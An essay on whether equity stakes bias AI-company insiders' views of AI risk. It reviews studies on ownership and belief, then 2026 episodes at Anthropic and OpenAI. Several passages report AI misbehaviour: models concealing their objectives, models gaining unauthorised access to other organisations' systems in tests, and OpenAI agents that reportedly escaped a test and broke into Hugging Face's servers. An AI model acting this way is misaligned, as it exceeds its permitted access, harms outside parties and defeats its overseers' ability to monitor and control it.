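The experiment most like employee ownership took place before Israel's 2015 election. Jha and Shayo (2018), in *Valuing Peace*, randomly assigned 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters to receive financial assets or not. The assets were worth about $50 or $100 and followed Israeli or Palestinian share prices, and people could trade them for up to seven weeks. Progress towards peace tends to raise share prices on both sides.

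Owning the assets cut support for parties sceptical of peace talks by 4 to 5 percentage points, from 36%, and raised support for parties that wanted to restart the talks by 4 to 6 points, from 25%. Because Jha and Shayo chose the owners at random, the difference can't be because supporters of peace talks were more likely to buy shares. Studies of AI employees do face that problem, because optimists may be more likely to join AI companies.

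Assets worth $50 changed people's votes almost as much as assets worth $100. The effect was at least as strong among people who had to give up their assets before the election and so had nothing left to gain. A year later, people's voting intentions still showed signs of it.

Jha and Shayo think following share prices made people reconsider the economic costs of conflict. The new owners predicted better results for Israel's economy from a peace agreement and became more willing to accept specific concessions. They may have learned something true, so the change isn't necessarily a bias. But the change suggests that a small holding can affect someone's opinions by changing what they pay attention to, and that selling it may not reverse the effect.

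Jha and Shayo caution that their comparisons between smaller groups, including the $50 and $100 groups, are exploratory. Both sums were also small, so a life-changing amount could still have a much stronger effect.

### Do high stakes make people more careful?

Shareholders profit from judging their company accurately, so if carelessness causes bias, a large enough stake might cure it.

*Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023) tested whether large rewards reduce reasoning errors among 1,236 university students in Nairobi. Some students could earn up to $1.30 for correct answers and others up to $130, more than their typical monthly income.

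One question concerned a disease that affects 1% of the people tested. The test detects 80% of cases but also gives a positive result to 9.6% of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people, 8 of the 10 with the disease and about 95 of the 990 without it would test positive, so a person who tests positive has about a 7.8% chance of having the disease. People usually guess much higher because they neglect how rare the disease is.

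Students who could earn $130 spent about 40% longer on their answers than students who could earn $1.30, but did hardly any better. Their error rate was significantly lower in only one of the six tasks, which used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Even with $130 at stake, between 40% and 90% of answers were wrong, depending on the task. A group of 68 economists and Harvard students had expected the larger reward to improve performance by about 25%.

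These students had no reason to want a particular answer, so the experiment didn't test how strongly money biases people towards a convenient belief. It does make it less likely that large stakes remove bias by making people think harder.

### Bankers who bought houses at the top

Traders of securities backed by home loans should have avoided buying expensive houses before the 2008 crisis if they knew that house prices were about to crash. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) used property records to check whether they avoided such purchases.

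The study compared 400 mid-level managers from the guest list of an industry conference in January 2006 with 400 stock analysts who did not cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property. The table gives the number of transactions per 100 homeowners in 2005, shortly before house prices peaked.

| Transactions per 100 homeowners, 2005 | Mortgage-securities managers | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
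|---|---|---|---|
| Bought an extra home or moved to a more expensive one | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Sold a home without replacing it | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |

The managers were buying more and selling less than the other groups, although the difference in purchases is statistically clear only when they are compared with the analysts. Their purchases and sales from 2000 to 2010 also turned out worse. Measured against keeping their original homes, their returns were 2.7 percentage points lower than the analysts' after adjusting for age.

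These managers seem to have believed that house prices were safe, whereas Jack Grubman and Henry Blodget privately disparaged shares that they publicly recommended. If money distorted the managers' judgement, it changed what they actually believed, and they lost their own money as a result.

One comparison hints that people with a larger stake in the boom misjudged it more. The 161 managers whose firms sold the securities did about 6 percentage points worse on their own homes than the 239 whose firms bought them. But the two groups may have differed in other ways, and Cheng and colleagues did not measure how much each person stood to gain.

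The property records also don't show whether the managers protected themselves in other ways, such as betting against housebuilders' shares. Their incomes were rising quickly too, which could explain some of the purchases. Cheng and colleagues accept that even a rational person might have missed the bubble. The study therefore shows that insiders can sincerely misjudge their own industry, but it doesn't show that money was the reason.

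### Executives' shares and misconduct

Chief executives often own millions of dollars of their company's stock, so studies of them involve sums closer to those at AI companies. Most of these studies examine whether executives with more equity are more likely to falsify accounts.

*Chief Executive Officer Equity Incentives and Accounting Irregularities* (Armstrong, Jagolinzer and Larcker, 2010) reviewed ten earlier studies. Eight had found that greater equity incentives went with more irregularities, and two had not. The eight differed on which kinds of equity mattered, and results differed even between studies that covered many of the same companies.

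Armstrong and colleagues used data from 2001 to 2005 to form 4,559 pairs of executives who worked in similar circumstances but had different equity incentives. The executives with stronger incentives had no more accounting irregularities than their counterparts, and possibly slightly fewer. These irregularities included corrected accounts, shareholder lawsuits and enforcement actions by the Securities and Exchange Commission. One explanation is that large shareholders lose the most when a fraud comes to light.

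Later research hasn't settled the question. *Executive Compensation and Misconduct* (Minor, 2016) found that strong pay incentives can raise the odds that a company breaks environmental law by 40% to 60%, with similar results for illegal accounting. *CEO equity incentives and financial misreporting* (Jayaraman and Milbourn) found a link between chief executives' equity and false accounts only at companies whose auditors had little expertise in the industry. A large stake may do little harm when someone competent checks the work, which could explain why earlier results conflict.

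The form of the equity may matter as much as the amount. *CEOs on the Edge* (Zhang, Bartol and colleagues, 2008) found that chief executives were more likely to manipulate earnings when they held fewer shares and more options with exercise prices above the current share price. *The Relation Between Equity Incentives and Misreporting* (Armstrong and Larcker) also examines how far executives' equity rewards risk-taking. According to a summary by Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, it is not enough to look only at how closely an executive's wealth follows the share price.

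If these findings apply to AI companies, Meta's executive options, which pay out only if its share price roughly doubles, may be more worrying than their dollar value suggests. An Anthropic founder has far more money at stake, but nearly all of it is in ordinary shares.

Like the court cases, these studies cover only misconduct that somebody discovered, so they provide little evidence about whether a large holding makes an honest person too optimistic.

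### Three possible curves

Bias could change with the size of a stake in at least three ways. It could keep rising, level off after a small sum, or rise at first and then fall once people have enough money to feel secure. The next table gives a made-up example of each, showing how many percentage points a stake takes off somebody's estimate of the chance of an AI disaster.

| Curve | Formula, where s is the stake in dollars | $1,000 | $1 million | $59 million | $27 billion |
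|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising | log₁₀(s) | 3.0 | 6.0 | 7.8 | 10.4 |
| Levels off | 6s ÷ (s + 1,000) | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Rises, then falls | log₁₀(s) ÷ (1 + s ÷ 30 million) | 3.0 | 5.8 | 2.6 | 0.0 |

These curves are close together at stakes of $1,000 and $1 million, but far apart at the stakes of the average Anthropic employee ($59 million) and a founder ($27 billion). An experiment with small sums could therefore fit all three curves without showing which is right for AI companies.

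Even the curve that keeps rising adds only one point each time the stake grows tenfold. It is hard to believe that bias grows in direct proportion to the money. A founder has about 460 times as much at stake as the average employee, so if the employee's estimate were 2 points too low, the founder's would be more than 900 points too low.

The best evidence that bias keeps rising with the stake comes from studies of doctors, who prescribed more of a drug after more or costlier meals, and of the managers who sold mortgage securities. Both findings have other plausible explanations. Minor's results also point this way, but they concern conduct rather than belief. An executive deciding whether to break a rule has more to gain from breaking it when the stake is larger, so the temptation to act badly could keep growing even if the effect on beliefs does not.

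For beliefs, the curve that levels off fits the experiments best. Israeli voters responded almost as much to $50 as to $100, and advisers favoured their clients even when they had nothing to gain. This support is weak because the voter comparison is exploratory and the adviser result comes from a small experiment. Jha and Shayo tested only the doubling from $50 to $100, and $100 would have to double about 19 more times to reach $59 million.

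Evidence that bias eventually falls is weaker still. Money could influence people less as they grow richer, especially if they have sold stock and have plenty of cash, but none of these studies compares people before and after they became financially secure. Armstrong and colleagues' result for chief executives is at best indirect support, since executives may avoid fraud because they have a lot to lose.

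If bias does level off early, a recent hire with $870,000 of Anthropic stock could be about as biased as an early employee with $260 million. Halving everyone's stock would then barely reduce the bias, and employees with large and small holdings would show almost no difference in judgement even if all of them were biased. The early employee could still do more damage, because people who joined early are more likely to influence the company's decisions.

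## Do people with large AI stakes play down the danger?

People with large AI stakes do not consistently play down the danger. Some of the people whose fortunes depend most on AI have given the strongest public warnings about it, and they kept giving them in 2026 as their stakes grew. Other conduct, including a $25 million political donation by OpenAI's president, fits the prediction that richer insiders are more reassuring. None of these episodes shows how much money changed what anyone believed or said.

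### The 2023 letter from OpenAI's staff

OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Three days later, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board reinstated him and resigned.

When OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, investors led by Thrive Capital were planning to buy employees' stock at a valuation of about $86 billion, around three times the valuation earlier that year. His removal put the sale in doubt, so employees had a financial reason to want him back. The sale went ahead in early 2024, after he returned.

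The signers did not mention the sale in their letter. They wrote that the board had undermined OpenAI's mission and was not competent to oversee the company. They objected that the board had told executives that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. People with most of their wealth in OpenAI would dislike that idea, but so would people who liked their jobs or thought OpenAI was more careful than its competitors.

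The letter is weak evidence of how staff judged the dangers of AI, because the board had not said that it removed Altman over safety. Any effect of money would also be hard to see, because so many people signed. If half the staff had stock to sell and all of them signed, at least eight in ten of the others must have signed too. Ilya Sutskever, who later valued his stake at about $7 billion, acted against his financial interest when he voted to remove Altman. Less than a week later, with the same stake, he acted in line with that interest by signing the letter asking for Altman back.

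### Greg Brockman's political donations

In 2025 Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that supports pro-AI candidates for Congress. OpenAI employees criticised the gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block AI regulation, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

At OpenAI's October 2025 share price, Brockman held about $17 billion of its stock, so he would have broken even if the donation raised OpenAI's value by 0.15%. Someone thinking only about money could plausibly have made the donation as an investment, but so could someone who sincerely believed that strict rules would delay cures for diseases. Brockman says he gave the money in a personal capacity.

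Leading the Future had expected another $25 million from the couple in early 2026, but the money never arrived. The New York Times reported this on September 30, but Brockman had told staff in an internal message in June that he had "no plans to donate more at this time" and felt terrible that the group had become such a distraction for them. He did not say that he had changed his mind about regulation.

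Brockman's stake had grown by almost half since October, so it can't explain why he stopped. Pressure from colleagues is a better explanation, and they held OpenAI stock too. In July some of them pledged more than $200,000 to a rival political group, the Guardrails Alliance. Their pledge is less than 1% of what the Brockmans gave, but it shows that owning OpenAI stock does not make everyone oppose regulation.

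### How Anthropic described the danger to investors

Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice in its S-1, and treats the problem of controlling AI mostly as an ordinary business matter. Anthropic does use the passive in its main sentence on the subject, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). It writes that "concerns have been raised", both inside and outside the company, that advanced AI could threaten humanity if developers don't take proper precautions. Anthropic doesn't say there whether its leaders share the concern, or give a probability. Dario Amodei has elsewhere put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, according to Nolan.

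Other passages are much blunter. Anthropic tells investors that:

- AI systems could take harmful actions "independently and at scale without human intervention"
- its models have become better at concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure how well they follow human intentions may decline
- the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from an AI catastrophe
- four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests.

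Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, calls the company's filing "unusually candid". Its risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing, but the length is weak evidence of candor because many of those words concern computing contracts, competitors and a dispute with the Pentagon. Mowshowitz has a good case that Anthropic played down the risk of extinction, but a weaker one that it played down the danger in general.

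Each of Anthropic's founders held stock worth about $14 billion at the last private price and was about to sell some of it to the people reading the prospectus. A mild description of the risks might have raised the price, but liability for misleading filings gave Anthropic's lawyers a reason to list everything. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) argues that Anthropic included the warning because securities law requires it.

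A filing written under both pressures is a poor guide to what the founders believe. Anthropic also couldn't easily have denied the danger. The State of AI pointed out before the filing that one of the company's research leaders, Evan Hubinger, had already publicly warned of human extinction under his own name.

### The July 2026 call for a way to slow down

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI may soon automate AI research and then improve faster than people can understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for slowing development everywhere at once (reprinted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

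The signers wanted the option of slowing down later, but they did not ask any company to slow down now. One policy expert who had spoken to many of them said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

Very rich insiders signed it. A copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) posted that day, in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, including Amodei and at least three of Anthropic's other six co-founders: Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark and Chris Olah. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division also signed. By August 2, the list had grown to 1,324 signatories, including Sutskever, according to Willison (2026).

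The next table compares the two companies whose staff depend most directly on AI. The stakes are valued at the share prices of the time, and the OpenAI figures are very rough.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures on July 28 | 533 | 330 |
| Share of all staff | About 10% | 6% to 8% |
| Average employee's stake | $30 million | $16 million to $24 million |

Anthropic's staff signed at least as often as OpenAI's, which we wouldn't expect if larger stakes simply made people more reassuring. Google and Meta supplied only 191 and 62 signatures, although their staff usually have much smaller stakes in AI. But most people at Google and Meta don't work on AI, and Anthropic has always attracted people who worry about it. The comparison shows that stock doesn't silence everyone who owns it, but it can't show what the same people would have done without the stock.

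Signing also cost them very little. Even if the whole statement raised the chance of a slowdown by one percentage point, and a slowdown cut Anthropic's value by 30%, one signature among 1,134 would have cost the average employee only about $80 in expected value. Signing didn't mean defying the boss either, since Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Even so, almost a quarter of the signers stayed anonymous.

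On the same day, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a more cheerful message. He presented "personal superintelligence" for everyone as protection against a future run by a few companies and governments, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). His fortune comes mostly from advertising, so it depends less on AI than Amodei's does. The simple prediction implies that Zuckerberg would be the less cheerful of the two, but two people are far too few to establish a pattern.

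### Warnings as the stakes grew

Following one person over time avoids some of the problems of comparing different people. Amodei is the best person to follow because his wealth changed so much in 2026.

In January, when Forbes put Amodei's fortune at about $3.7 billion, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and might lack the maturity to use it. By July, when he signed the statement, his stake was worth about $14 billion. In September he wrote in an essay that AI development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. He repeated the point on November 19, Anthropic's first day of trading, which ended with his stake worth about $23 billion. He had given his estimate of 10% to 25% as early as 2023, when Anthropic was worth less than 1% of what it is now.

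Amodei's warnings therefore did not soften as he grew richer. Some of his staff are at least as alarmed. After Jacob Coxon resigned in September, Anthropic's head of alignment, who works on making AI follow human intentions, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone, according to Fortune (2026). Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that one of Coxon's former colleagues put the chance of human extinction above 10%.

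*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published five days after the IPO, described private debates at both companies. More than two dozen sources said many employees thought unreleased models had become too powerful to release safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. The average Anthropic employee then had awards worth about $42 million, and stopping would have put much of that at risk.

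Employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought their leaders had lost touch with how serious the risks were. If they are right, the richest insiders may be more complacent, as the simple prediction that large stakes lead people to play down the danger implies. But the employees were criticising decisions, and executives can share their fears and still decide differently because they expect a competitor to press ahead.

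In their defense, OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us" and had delayed training a recent model to improve security. Such a delay is better evidence of sincerity than a statement, but Anthropic has not said how long it lasted or what it cost.

The report shows that some people with valuable stock are still alarmed, but it can't show how common this is. Its two dozen sources are well under 1% of the two companies' combined staff, and worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter.

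### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

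The researchers give a different account. Korbak said he was told he was fired because of how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident in July, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems easy to monitor. The three researchers wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

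OpenAI has not published what the three disclosed, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both could be partly true if they broke a rule that managers enforce more strictly when the information is embarrassing. OpenAI was negotiating with investors who were offering to value it at $1.2 trillion or more, so it had money at stake, but a company raising money would also want to punish a genuine leak.

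Wang had signed the July statement, but more than 300 of her colleagues had too, so her signature alone can't explain her dismissal. The amount of equity the three held is not public. Unlike Coxon, they did not choose to leave, so the case doesn't show that they were willing to give up money.

The dismissals may matter more for their effect on what other employees say from now on. The three wrote that they feared OpenAI's way of discussing the case had discouraged open disagreement. If employees go quiet after October, outsiders could mistake their fear of losing their jobs and unvested stock for confidence that AI is safe.

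### Sincere, good for business or just cheap?

In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, Goedecke writes that many readers of Coxon's resignation post doubted that AI researchers could really believe AI is that dangerous. Some called the post a campaign for regulation, self-promotion or a way to lift AI companies' share prices. Goedecke replies that people in the field have been writing about the danger since the mid-2000s. OpenAI and Anthropic did not exist then, so nobody had stock in them to promote. This is good evidence that many researchers sincerely believe in the danger, but their companies may still benefit from that belief.

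A warning can work as an advertisement because a product that sounds powerful enough to threaten humanity also sounds capable of professional work such as accounting. The State of AI argues that talk of extinction did Anthropic little harm and helped it stand out from competitors. The same Axios report that described staff as frightened of their unreleased models also mentioned that one of those models had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's shares closed at $81.91 on the day the report appeared and at $106.45 six days later. Many things affect a share price in a week, but the report evidently did no lasting damage.

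Some warnings about AI are more plausible as advertising than others. Anonymous employees get no personal credit for what they tell reporters, and few customers want a model that hides its objectives or breaks into other companies' computers.

Warnings about extinction may also cost insiders little money because investors ignore them. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the financial firm Siebert, said he worried far less about AI ending humanity than about operational or security failures, according to Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026). Selling shares doesn't protect investors from extinction, so a founder can talk about it without losing much money. A founder would lose far more by telling customers that the company can't keep their data secure, so how insiders talk about ordinary failures is probably a better test of their honesty.

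According to Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic will not slow down alone and plans to use AI to build better AI, because it expects to lose to its competitors otherwise. Amodei and his co-founders warned about that same process in July, but they say competition leaves them little choice. That may be true, but it is also the kind of convenient belief Coxon described.

Bias from a financial stake would show up in what insiders say about their competitors and about their own company's safety work, rather than in their public warnings about AI in general.

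### Why these episodes can't isolate the effect of money

The obvious way to look for bias is to ask insiders and outsiders the same question, but no published survey appears to compare AI staff who have equity with similar staff who don't. The largest survey of AI researchers, run by the research group AI Impacts in 2023, had 2,778 respondents, and the median respondent put the chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 5%. The survey didn't ask who owned equity, and its headline results combine academic and industry researchers.

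Even a clear gap in worry between industry and academic researchers would be hard to interpret. Company researchers might be less worried because optimists are more likely to take those jobs, or more worried because they have seen unreleased models that academics haven't. Either explanation's effect could hide an opposite effect of money.

Amodei's case avoids the problem of comparing different people, but AI became much more capable during the same months that he became much richer. Suppose new evidence would have raised his estimate of the risk from 15% to 30% if he had owned no stock, but his stake lowered it by 10 percentage points. His estimate would then have risen to 20%, so he would have sounded more worried than before while underestimating the danger by a third.

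Silence is also hard to interpret, because outsiders can't tell whether bias explains it. About nine in ten Anthropic employees had not signed the July statement on the day it came out. Some may think the danger is exaggerated, and others may have thought the statement too weak, been on holiday or disliked petitions.
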